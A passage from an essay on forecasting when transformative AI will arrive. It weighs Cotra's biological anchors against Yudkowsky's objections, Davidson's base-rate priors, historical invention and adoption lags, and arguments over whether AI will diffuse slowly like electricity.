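Yudkowsky thinks Cotra repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity, and that trying several versions of a bad method doesn't fix it. He expects AI developers to look for methods that need less computing power, some of which nobody outside their laboratories can foresee. He argues that assuming the required computing power halves steadily every two or three years doesn't capture this. It would imply that someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power, although researchers in 2006 could barely train deep networks.

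He also cites a half-joking law from the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's report seems to fit, with a median about thirty years away. According to a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, social pressure may have pushed such estimates towards later dates, though this is hard to disprove. But the model's median was hard to shift. When Scott Alexander changed the weights, the spending limit and several growth rates to suit his own views, it moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

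Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in December 2021 with *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He pointed out that the report doesn't assume people will build transformative AI by Cotra's route. He argued that once that route becomes affordable, somebody will probably take it or a cheaper one, so the report's date is a soft upper limit. The title of another of his essays, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, makes the same point. He thought the data fitted Platt's law poorly, and noted that people who used the same report had reached medians ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40.

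Karnofsky defended Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. He argued that most people at the time would have called human-level AI absurdly remote, so the forecast will look impressive if the technology arrives between 2025 and 2040, where he guessed Yudkowsky's median lay.

Yudkowsky had rejected the upper limit in advance because he doubted that Cotra's route would work. He suspected that the gains from scaling up the design of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would level off not far beyond that model. In his 2026 review of Cotra's report for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander found that more computing power had kept improving AI roughly as she expected, and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had replaced deep learning.

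But Cotra also thought it most reasonable to treat her result as a rough central estimate, and it has proved a poor one. Her biggest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which efficiency had doubled every 16 months, but she chose a slower rate, about 30% a year, because she expected slower progress on harder problems. The real figure was about 200%. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

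A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate mattered. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, so reaching 10³³ meant a ten-billion-fold increase. Alexander puts the expected growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. The increase would take 18 years at the expected rate, until 2038, and just under ten at the actual rate, until 2030. Cotra's median was later than 2038 partly because she gave weight to estimates larger than 10³³. When a reviewer put the newer growth figures into an updated version of her model, it also gave 2030.

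This gives both sides some support. The date was too late, as Yudkowsky had said it would be, because of an error in estimating the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could graph. But better measurements of that growth corrected the error, and the method remained in use. Nobody in 2020 had the measurements from the next five years, so there was good reason to distrust the median then.

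### Cotra's revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. She had previously pictured AI that could do almost all scientific work, and she updated mainly because she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough to make AI transformative. If building an AI scientist would otherwise take ten more years, a tenfold speed-up in AI research would cut that to one.

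She also thought an AI system could learn to do research from short tasks, which take less computation to train on. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. But companies had found fewer profitable uses for language models than she had expected, which pointed to a later date.

One commenter noticed that Cotra's numbers implied that the probability would rise by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on AI was growing too fast to last, so a later slowdown made sense, though she wasn't sure of its exact shape. The commenter could question this drop because Cotra had published her numbers, whereas nobody could check Yudkowsky's intuitions in this way.

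### Sceptics without a method

Some people who expect AGI to be far off also decline to name a median. One sceptic, answering an online poll about the next 275 years, said they had no idea how to choose a year, so they drew a random number between 1 and 275. They got 133, which made their median 2158. A second draw gave 2083. They knew of no way to tell which year was better, or to improve on the random numbers. They cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, since predicting it would mean already having it. If AGI depends on a theory of intelligence that no one has yet found, its date depends on when someone finds that theory.

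Yet the same person put the chance of AGI by 2035 below 0.01%. A forecaster can be confident about the next decade and very unsure about the next century, as weather forecasters are about days and months, but odds of 10,000 to 1 need strong support, and ignorance doesn't provide it. The random numbers give a 3.6% chance of AGI in the first ten years, more than 360 times the sceptic's limit. If nobody can foresee the missing discovery, the sceptic can't be so sure that it won't come soon, or that AGI needs it.

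### Reports that describe several paths

Speaking for people who disagree gives official bodies another reason not to name a year. More than 100 experts work on the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries. Its second edition, from February 2026, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply, especially if AI starts to speed up AI research. The report doesn't choose a central path or give a date for human-level AI.

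Because the report gives a cause for each path, governments know what to watch for. In November, METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, which is evidence for the third path. But the three paths cover almost everything that could happen, so almost no outcome could prove the report wrong. Officials can also pick whichever path suits them, as they can with Ord's range. The report could make that harder by publishing the range of probabilities that individual contributors give to each path, which wouldn't require them to agree on a forecast.

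### What behaviour reveals

Yudkowsky concedes that he must have an implicit distribution, unless he is acting incoherently, and that his behaviour suggests a median "well before 2050". Critics have tried to work out the year. Karnofsky guessed between 2025 and 2040, another inferred 2028 to 2030, and a third settled on 2029 by combining several public remarks with Yudkowsky's bets.

Those bets are weaker evidence than they look. Astral Codex Ten mentions that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Anyone who bets on the end of the world has to receive the money first, because they couldn't collect it afterward. Suppose someone takes £100 today and promises to pay back £200 in 13 years if humanity survives. At 5% interest the £100 grows to about £189, so the bet pays on average for anyone who sees more than a 6% chance of extinction, even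 though the terms seem to imply a belief that the chance is at least 50%.

It is also hard to infer people's medians from their plans. If Yudkowsky did divide his effort equally between arrival before and after 2040, his median need not be 2040. The hedging formula from the previous section implies that someone who thinks preparing for early arrival does twice as much good as preparing for late arrival should split their effort equally when the chance of early arrival is only one in three. Urgency is even weaker evidence of a person's median, since a 20% chance of disaster within five years would justify great urgency.

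He reveals more when he attacks other people's dates, because he makes a forecast of his own without naming a year. In the dialogue in his 2021 essay, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy catches him claiming both that Cotra's estimate provides almost no information and that it is too late. He replies that her method is worthless and that, on quite different grounds, he also thinks her dates are too late.

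In a later online exchange, one critic argued that Yudkowsky had fought hard against medians around 2050 but had hardly objected to very early dates. The critic thought that Yudkowsky's implied forecast will have done worse than Cotra's stated one if AI able to destroy humanity comes after 2037. Yudkowsky replied that he had disliked the title *AI 2027*, which he thought would damage its authors' credibility once that year came, but had kept quiet because he expected objections to have no effect. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained before the launch.

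So his behaviour shows which side of 2050 his median is on, which is roughly what he conceded, and little more. The years that critics have inferred depend on guesses about his motives.

### Holding someone to account without a year

A forecaster who states no probabilities can't lose a bet or get a bad score, but can't get a good score either. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit just for making a prediction, even though he thought it very unlikely to come true. If people remember only the failed predictions, forecasters will learn to stop making them.

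Yudkowsky says that anyone who really knows enough to time AGI should be able to make bold predictions about nearer events. His own essay contains some such predictions, so the same test can be applied to him. Alexander concludes that the new paradigm hasn't appeared, but that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect AI before 2050. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better, and so far the first seems to be happening. Readers can therefore judge his explanation separately from his conclusion, without needing a median for either.

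He also advises people with no special knowledge of timing to adopt a general policy that works with at most two years' warning, or less if they aren't watching closely. Under that policy, any essential preparation that takes longer than two years has to start now, whether AI is expected in 2030 or 2045.

The advice doesn't help the foundation from the previous section, which needs to know whether the chance of arrival within five years is above or below 67%. Someone who refuses to give any probabilities can't answer that, but someone who only refuses to name a year can still say "below", just as the person with the box could say "under 70 pounds", and the foundation can hold them to that answer.

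A forecaster can also tie a prediction to a warning sign instead of a year. For example, they might say in advance that if AI doubles the speed of AI research at a leading company, they will expect full automation of that research within three years. This prediction can turn out wrong only if the doubling happens, but from then on it has a fixed deadline, like a forecast that names a year.

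## How long past inventions took to arrive

A forecaster who distrusts every model of AI progress can still look at how long other inventions took. The invention lag is the time from a stated goal, or a known principle, to the first working example. If lags were similar across technologies, a forecaster could add the typical lag to the date AI research began and get a central date for human-level AI without knowing how AI works.

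### Flight and fission

Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. He cites two of the best-known cases. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and the brothers flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one in 1942.

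Wilbur Wright was indeed pessimistic, but his figure of fifty years is unreliable. It comes from a speech he gave in Paris in 1908, which *Great Aviation Quotes* reproduces. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, who said he had predicted that people would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered him saying "not within a thousand years". All three versions are recollections, and the predicted wait grew longer as the story was retold.

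Wright was discouraged because the 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published tables implied. He expected the missing knowledge to take decades to find, but the brothers found it in a few months. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested more than 200 wing shapes and worked out better figures. Their 1902 glider was about twice as efficient as any before it.

The story about Fermi is more misleading. The physicist Leo Szilard recounts the conversation in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. Around the end of January 1939, he and Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi saw a "remote possibility" that uranium released neutrons when it split, which would allow a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10%.

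At the time nobody knew whether fission released extra neutrons, as a physicist who talked with Szilard that month recalls on Web of Stories. On 3 March, Szilard and a colleague detected them in a single afternoon. Fermi, who had thought of the possibility independently, also found them in his own experiment, and he and Szilard spent the following months trying to design a chain reaction. Fermi hadn't forecast a date. His 10% was a guess about an unmeasured fact of physics, and it was out of date within weeks.

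Szilard himself is a better example for Yudkowsky's argument, because he was one of the strongest believers in a chain reaction and gave up four years before the first reactor ran. He had the idea in September 1933, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium.

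Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, called atomic power "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* points out that he was speaking only of the means and knowledge then available. He was right about those, since nobody had yet discovered fission.

A forecast can match the true odds and still look foolish in hindsight. A commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm* gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, an engineer with a 5% chance of success each year would correctly forecast an expected wait of twenty years every year, and the last forecast before success would look as foolish as Wright's.

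Stories like these show that experts may give no warning before a breakthrough, but they can't establish that experts are usually too pessimistic. People rarely collect the opposite cases, in which an expert predicted an invention within twenty years and it still hadn't arrived after fifty.

### Goals that came late

Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, in the 1830s, but he never finished it, and nobody built a working programmable computer until the 1940s. His engineering was probably good enough. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed one of his simpler calculating machines, to tolerances that Victorian workshops could have met, and it worked. Babbage ran out of money and had few successors, so the century-long delay partly reflects how little effort went into building one.

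At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In December 2022, an American laboratory first got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, though the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released. Despite decades of research, no fusion plant yet supplies customers with electricity.

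| Goal | Start of the clock | First working example | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | George Cayley's fixed-wing design, 1799 | 1903 | 104 years |
| Powered flight | The Wrights' first serious interest, 1899 | 1903 | 4 years |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Szilard's idea, 1933 | 1942 | 9 years |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Discovery of fission, 1938 | 1942 | 4 years |
| Programmable computer | Babbage's design, 1837 | 1941 | 104 years |
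| Fusion power | Bhabha's forecast, 1955 | None yet | 71 years so far |

The lag for flight is 4 years if counted from 1899 and 104 if counted from 1799. Wilbur Wright gave the 1899 date in a legal deposition, quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, and added that people then treated human flight as the "standard of impossibility". The lag for AI also depends on the starting date. Most people count from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, which makes the lag 70 years so far. It would be nearly 190 years counting from Babbage and 14 counting from the deep-learning boom of 2012.

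### Counting the goals nobody has reached

A few famous cases can't establish a typical lag, so some people have tried to count more. In 2022 a commenter on an online forum made a rough list of grand technical challenges and when people had solved them. The commenter used it to estimate a median of about 35 years for human-level AI, before considering anything specific to the field, and thought recent progress was fast enough to justify an earlier date. It's unclear whether the 35 years are the typical time from setting a challenge to meeting it, which AI passed in 1991, or the remaining wait, which would put the median date at 2057.

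*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, gives a more careful list of 11 examples of ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. The list contains only successes, a bias that Davidson acknowledges, so it gives little support to the many current forecasts close to 2031, which is 75 years after 1956.

Leaving out failures can shorten the apparent lag a great deal. Suppose people set ten goals 50 years ago and have reached five of them, after 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. The median among the successes is 20 years. But people had reached only three of the ten goals by then, and it took 40 years to reach half, so the median for all ten is at least 40 years and could be much longer.

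The calculation is harder when people set the goals at different times. Suppose they set five more goals 15 years ago and have reached none of them. Dropping these would throw away evidence, but treating them as permanent failures would be unfair, because they have had only 15 years. Statisticians solve this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each goal only for as long as anyone has been able to observe it. It works out the share of goals that survived each success and multiplies the shares together:

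14/15 × 13/14 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 54%

The first two fractions include all 15 goals, but by year 20 the newer five are no longer counted, leaving eight open goals. An estimated 54% of goals would still be open after 40 years, so the median is more than 40 years.

Bergal applied this method to mathematics in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), written for AI Impacts, a research group that also worked on Grace and colleagues' surveys. The data were the dates when mathematicians posed and, in some cases, settled conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely.

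On an exponential curve, a conjecture's chance of being settled in the next year doesn't depend on its age. Here that chance is 0.693 ÷ 117, or about 1 in 170. If human-level AI were like one of these conjectures, its median date would still be 117 years away, as it was in 1956.

Hard problems are more likely to become famous, which biases the estimated half-life upward, but people may also forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would bias it downward. Bergal thinks the figures are relevant to AI only to the extent that the field's open theoretical problems resemble problems in mathematics.

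The half-life also comes from a time when only people worked on conjectures. Scientific American describes how language models began to help with the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They mostly did a kind of literature search, but in at least two early cases a model proved an unsolved result with little human input. AI has become much better at mathematics since then. More people are working on the problems too. Quanta Magazine (2026) profiles Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and took six months off in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because language models were getting so capable. He later became one of the most active commenters on a website about the Erdős problems. Much more mathematical work is now done each year, so the old yearly rate no longer applies.

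### Laplace's rule and seventy years of failure

Davidson tries to estimate what someone should expect after 70 years without success, which none of these medians directly shows. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received a yearly report on how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI has arrived. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

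He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace's answer was (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

For AI, each year is a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Suppose there have been *m* years of failure, and the forecaster's initial doubts are worth *b* further failures, set against one imaginary success. The chance that next year also fails is (*b* + *m*) ÷ (*b* + *m* + 1). The chance for the year after is (*b* + *m* + 1) ÷ (*b* + *m* + 2), and so on. When these are multiplied, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

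chance of no success in the next *n* years = (*b* + *m*) ÷ (*b* + *m* + *n*)

This equals one half when *n* = *b* + *m*, so the median wait is *b* + *m* years. Laplace's own rule uses *b* = 1, so with *m* = 70 the median wait is 71 years and the median date is 2097.

Davidson thinks this version of the rule is far too optimistic about new technologies. It would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. Two-year trials lower the ten-year chance to 83%, and one-month trials raise it to 99%. He compares using the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, although everyone knows buildings usually last much longer.

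He therefore chooses *b* by asking how likely success seemed in the first year of research. A chance of 1 in 300 corresponds to *b* = 299, which makes the median wait 369 years.

| Chance of success in the first year | *b* | Chance in the ten years from 2027 | Median wait | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 12% | 71 years | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 49 | 8% | 119 years | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 6% | 169 years | 2195 |
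| 1/300 | 299 | 2.6% | 369 years | 2395 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.9% | 1,069 years | 3095 |

These distributions are even more lopsided than those AI forecasters usually publish. The most likely single year is always the next one, because the chance of a first success falls every year after that. Under Laplace's rule, the 80% interval runs from 8 to 639 years. The mean is infinite because the chance of still waiting falls too slowly. The ministry from the first section pays every year until AI arrives, so its expected bill would be infinite, even with a 12% chance of stopping within ten years.

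Each year of failure also moves the median date two years later, because the median wait grows by a year and starts a year later. With the 20-sided die, the median wait stays the same because the player knows the odds. Here the forecaster has to estimate the odds, and each failure suggests they are worse than estimated.

But that sign is weak for anyone who was doubtful to begin with. Seventy failures reduce a 1 in 300 chance only to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that "we've been trying for ages" is a poor argument against AGI arriving soon. A very low probability has to come from people's initial doubts. The sceptic from the previous section, who gave AGI less than a 0.01% chance by 2035, would have had to start with a first-year chance of about 1 in 90,000.

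### What AI resembles

The first-year chance matters more than anything else in the method, and it depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to AI. Davidson uses four:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals that a serious scientific field is pursuing | above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
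| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least informative |

The second class guards against absurd results. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and the method gives each a high chance of success, it will predict a revolution every few years. The third class is tiny, because Davidson assumes only two past inventions had a comparable effect and suspects there may have been none. He thinks the conjectures, which have the best data, are the class least like AI.

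He settles on 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. In the table of waits, moving from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100 brings the median forward by 200 years, from 2395 to 2195. Both readings are equally defensible, so a forecaster can't present 2395 as the date implied by history.

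Other forecasts use quite different reference classes. Epoch AI describes one model based on how often the economy has shifted to a radically faster mode of growth, and another based on how often researchers make major discoveries in AI. Both medians also fall after 2100, and the second falls after 3000. All of these models put AGI far away partly because none of them takes into account what AI can already do.

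### Years, researchers or computing power

Counting years treats 1960 and 2020 as equally good chances to build AGI, although far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson's second version therefore counts research, defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have ever done. Publications suggest that the field was growing by about 11% a year, which gives about ten trials a year. The 4.3% growth rate of American research as a whole would give about four.

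Davidson sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at the ordinary 4.3% would get the same forecast as before. Because AI grew faster, the central chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, rises from 4% to 8%. The chance rises less than the number of trials because faster growth also means more failed trials since 1956.

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Davidson counts from the computing power one dollar could buy in 1956 to that used to train GPT-3 in 2020, about 18 tenfold increases. The choice of unit matters, as a simplified calculation shows. If each tenfold increase is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a median of 19 more trials. These would take about 69 years at the average pace from 1956 to 2020, or 27 years at fivefold growth a year. But no budget could pay for all 19, which would require more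 computation than Cotra estimates for the whole of animal evolution.

In Davidson's full calculation, counting computing power raises the central estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 to 15%. That estimate depends on how much companies will spend on training. His cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run of 2036 would cost $100 million. By 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that training GPT-4 cost more than that.

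Moving the start date back to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, lowers Davidson's central estimate of the chance by 2036 only from 4% to 3%. Ancient years contained very little invention, so he weights years by technological progress, and the 7,000 years before 1956 count as about 140 modern ones. If every year counted equally, the chance would be only 0.2%. A late start can matter more. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, removes most of the failures and raises his high estimate for the research version from 15% to 25%.

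One comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the report, suggests counting the people who are interested in when AI will arrive. If their number keeps doubling until AI arrives, about half of them will live during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen one should expect AI soon. But the argument assumes that interest grows until AI arrives and then stops. People during an earlier boom in interest could have used the same argument and been wrong.

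Davidson combines his three versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

### Steps instead of trials

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong copy calls the method useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" whose odds could be used to estimate those of later trials. The objection has some force, because the model treats 1956 as the most likely year for AGI to arrive, although nobody at Dartmouth made a discrete attempt at it that year comparable to rolling a die.

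Davidson replies that the trials are only a device for spreading probability over different amounts of effort. He also tested more realistic models, in which researchers have to finish several independent parts before they have AGI. In these models, success is very unlikely in the early decades, but after about 50 years the yearly chance of success is within a factor of two of the simple model's. With 100 parts, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 6.9%.

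The models agree because they contain no information about how many parts are finished, and in each one it is possible that only one part remains. This information was left out on purpose, but most readers know something about the progress made since 1956. Someone who thought then that a machine would have to play chess, hold a conversation, write programs and prove theorems has since seen machines do all four, and has good reason to think that fewer parts remain.

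### How much weight the base rate keeps

Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, assuming only that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. When he also assumed that nobody would build it by 2025, the estimate fell to 4.6%. The unadjusted estimate falls even though AI went from GPT-3 to systems that write much of their developers' code in those five years, because the model's only input from that period is that nobody built AGI.

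A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to include the missing evidence. The forecaster estimates how many times more likely recent progress would be if AGI were less than ten years away than if it were further off, and multiplies the prior odds by that ratio.

| First-year chance | AGI within ten years, base rate only | If the evidence favours it 50 to 1 | If the evidence favours it 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
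| 1/2 | 12% | 88% | 99% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 58% | 96% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 32% | 90% |

The choice of reference class still matters a great deal at a ratio of 50 to 1, but hardly matters at 1,000 to 1. A ratio of 50 seems defensible, since it would be surprising to see AI speed up its own development centuries before AGI. A ratio of 1,000 is harder to justify, because fast progress can stall. The main measure of performance in magnetic fusion machines doubled about every two years from around 1970 to the late 1990s, then the record barely moved for two decades, mainly because the next big machine was expensive and late. Coding speed-ups, time horizons and revenue also describe the same few AI systems, so a forecaster can't count each of them as separate evidence.

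Most forecasters have given recent evidence more weight than the base rate. When Epoch AI compared forecasts from the early 2020s, the models based on historical rates had medians after 2100, while Cotra's model had a median of 2052 and the forecasting team Samotsvety had one of 2043. Samotsvety had moved its dates much earlier, largely because it was relying less on models based on historical rates. Davidson says his method isn't useful when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving.

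The base rate still matters if the current approach fails. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that today's methods will produce AGI within ten years. In the other 20% of cases the methods stall, and the wait follows Laplace's rule, shown in the first row of the table of waits. The median is then less than ten years away and does not depend on past inventions. But the date with a 90% chance of arrival is 2097, because AGI will still not have arrived by then in half of the stalled cases. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 instead, that date is 2195.

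## How long inventions took to spread

Human-level AI could be feasible years before it changes most people's jobs. The HLMI surveys deliberately exclude the later date by instructing respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The adoption lag, the time from the first working example to widespread use, has lasted decades for some technologies. One forecaster might give 2034 for AI that could do most office jobs, and another might give 2050 for AI actually doing half of them. If both expect adoption to take about 16 years, they agree about when the technology will be capable of the work.

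### Electric motors in American factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied that something similar had happened with electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, almost two decades after Thomas Edison introduced central power stations. The later figures below come from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999).

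| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Electricity took 38 years from Edison's first stations in 1881 to supply half of factory power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, factory owners mostly used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafting, so little else changed. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and it didn't pay to replace an old one that still worked.

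Electricity also had to become cheap. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. By then, power companies had built regional networks and largely escaped regulation by individual towns.

For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 the figure was more than 5%. Electricity accounts for only part of the increase, because the United States also ended mass immigration from Europe in those years. Real industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% over a decade, and employers became more selective about whom they hired and kept them longer. David and Wright think electrification and the changes in the labour market reinforced each other.

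David used this history to argue that 1990 was too early to be disappointed with computers. He also warned against using it to predict how fast computers would spread, because their spread depended on decisions companies and governments hadn't yet made. The same warning applies to using 38 years as the lag for AI.

### Adoption lags in many countries

A single technology in one country may be unusual. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated the lag between invention and adoption for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They often had no record of when a country first adopted a technology, so they inferred the date from how its use grew. Use grows fastest soon after a technology arrives and then settles towards a steady trend, so a country whose growth is still slowing sharply probably adopted the technology recently. About two-thirds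 of their estimates were precise and plausible enough to use.

The average lag was 47 years, above the median of 35 because a few very long lags pulled it up. The version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010 gives an average of 45 years. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend began long before computers, but it can't continue forever because the lag would eventually fall below zero.

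*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

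Solar power and electric cars show that a recent invention can still spread slowly if it stays expensive or needs new infrastructure. In Fink and colleagues' full data, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented, which implies a lag of about 8 years for something invented in 2022. A trend fitted only to inventions since 1990 implies less than 2 years. But that trend is based on three generations of mobile network, each an upgrade of the one before, and its data include everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

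Both studies also measure only the time until a country starts using a technology. By any such measure, the United States had electric power in 1881, but its factories took another 38 years to adopt it widely. These lags are therefore a poor guide to when AI will do half of all office work, though they suggest that forecasters should expect less delay than with electricity.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

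The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Their later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), splits adoption into two stages. Individuals first have to learn to use the products, which happens slowly but fairly predictably. Organisations and laws then have to change, which is much less certain because many people have to agree. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

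Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Doctors, for example, face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

They warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but they may not use it for much. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. The distinction still holds, although these figures are from 2025 or earlier and are weak evidence of current use.

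The argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind, because most of the obstacles lie outside the AI. Their view is therefore hard to test with benchmarks. They could also accept Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder and still expect most offices to look familiar ten years later. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which looks less remote since METR's report on Anthropic.

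### AI that installs itself

Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign the factories they powered, a sufficiently capable AI could plan its own introduction. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), Patel calls slow diffusion an excuse for models that lack the abilities employers need. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled, experienced immigrants join an economy immediately and that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel adds that an AI would be easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes.

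But immigrants join an economy whose contracts, licences and insurance were already designed for people. Even a skilled foreign surgeon usually has to requalify before operating. Byrnes's comparison works better for a marketing department than for a hospital, but even in marketing, someone has to decide to hire the AI and accept responsibility for its mistakes.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* questions whether organisations are as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor think. It gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. The company briefly took it down, and after it was restored, millions of people went back to asking it for facts. This shows that some companies will release unreliable AI and that the public will use it, but a chatbot on a social network isn't a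 high-stakes use in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The group's main reply is that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant.

### Alexander's estimate of the gap

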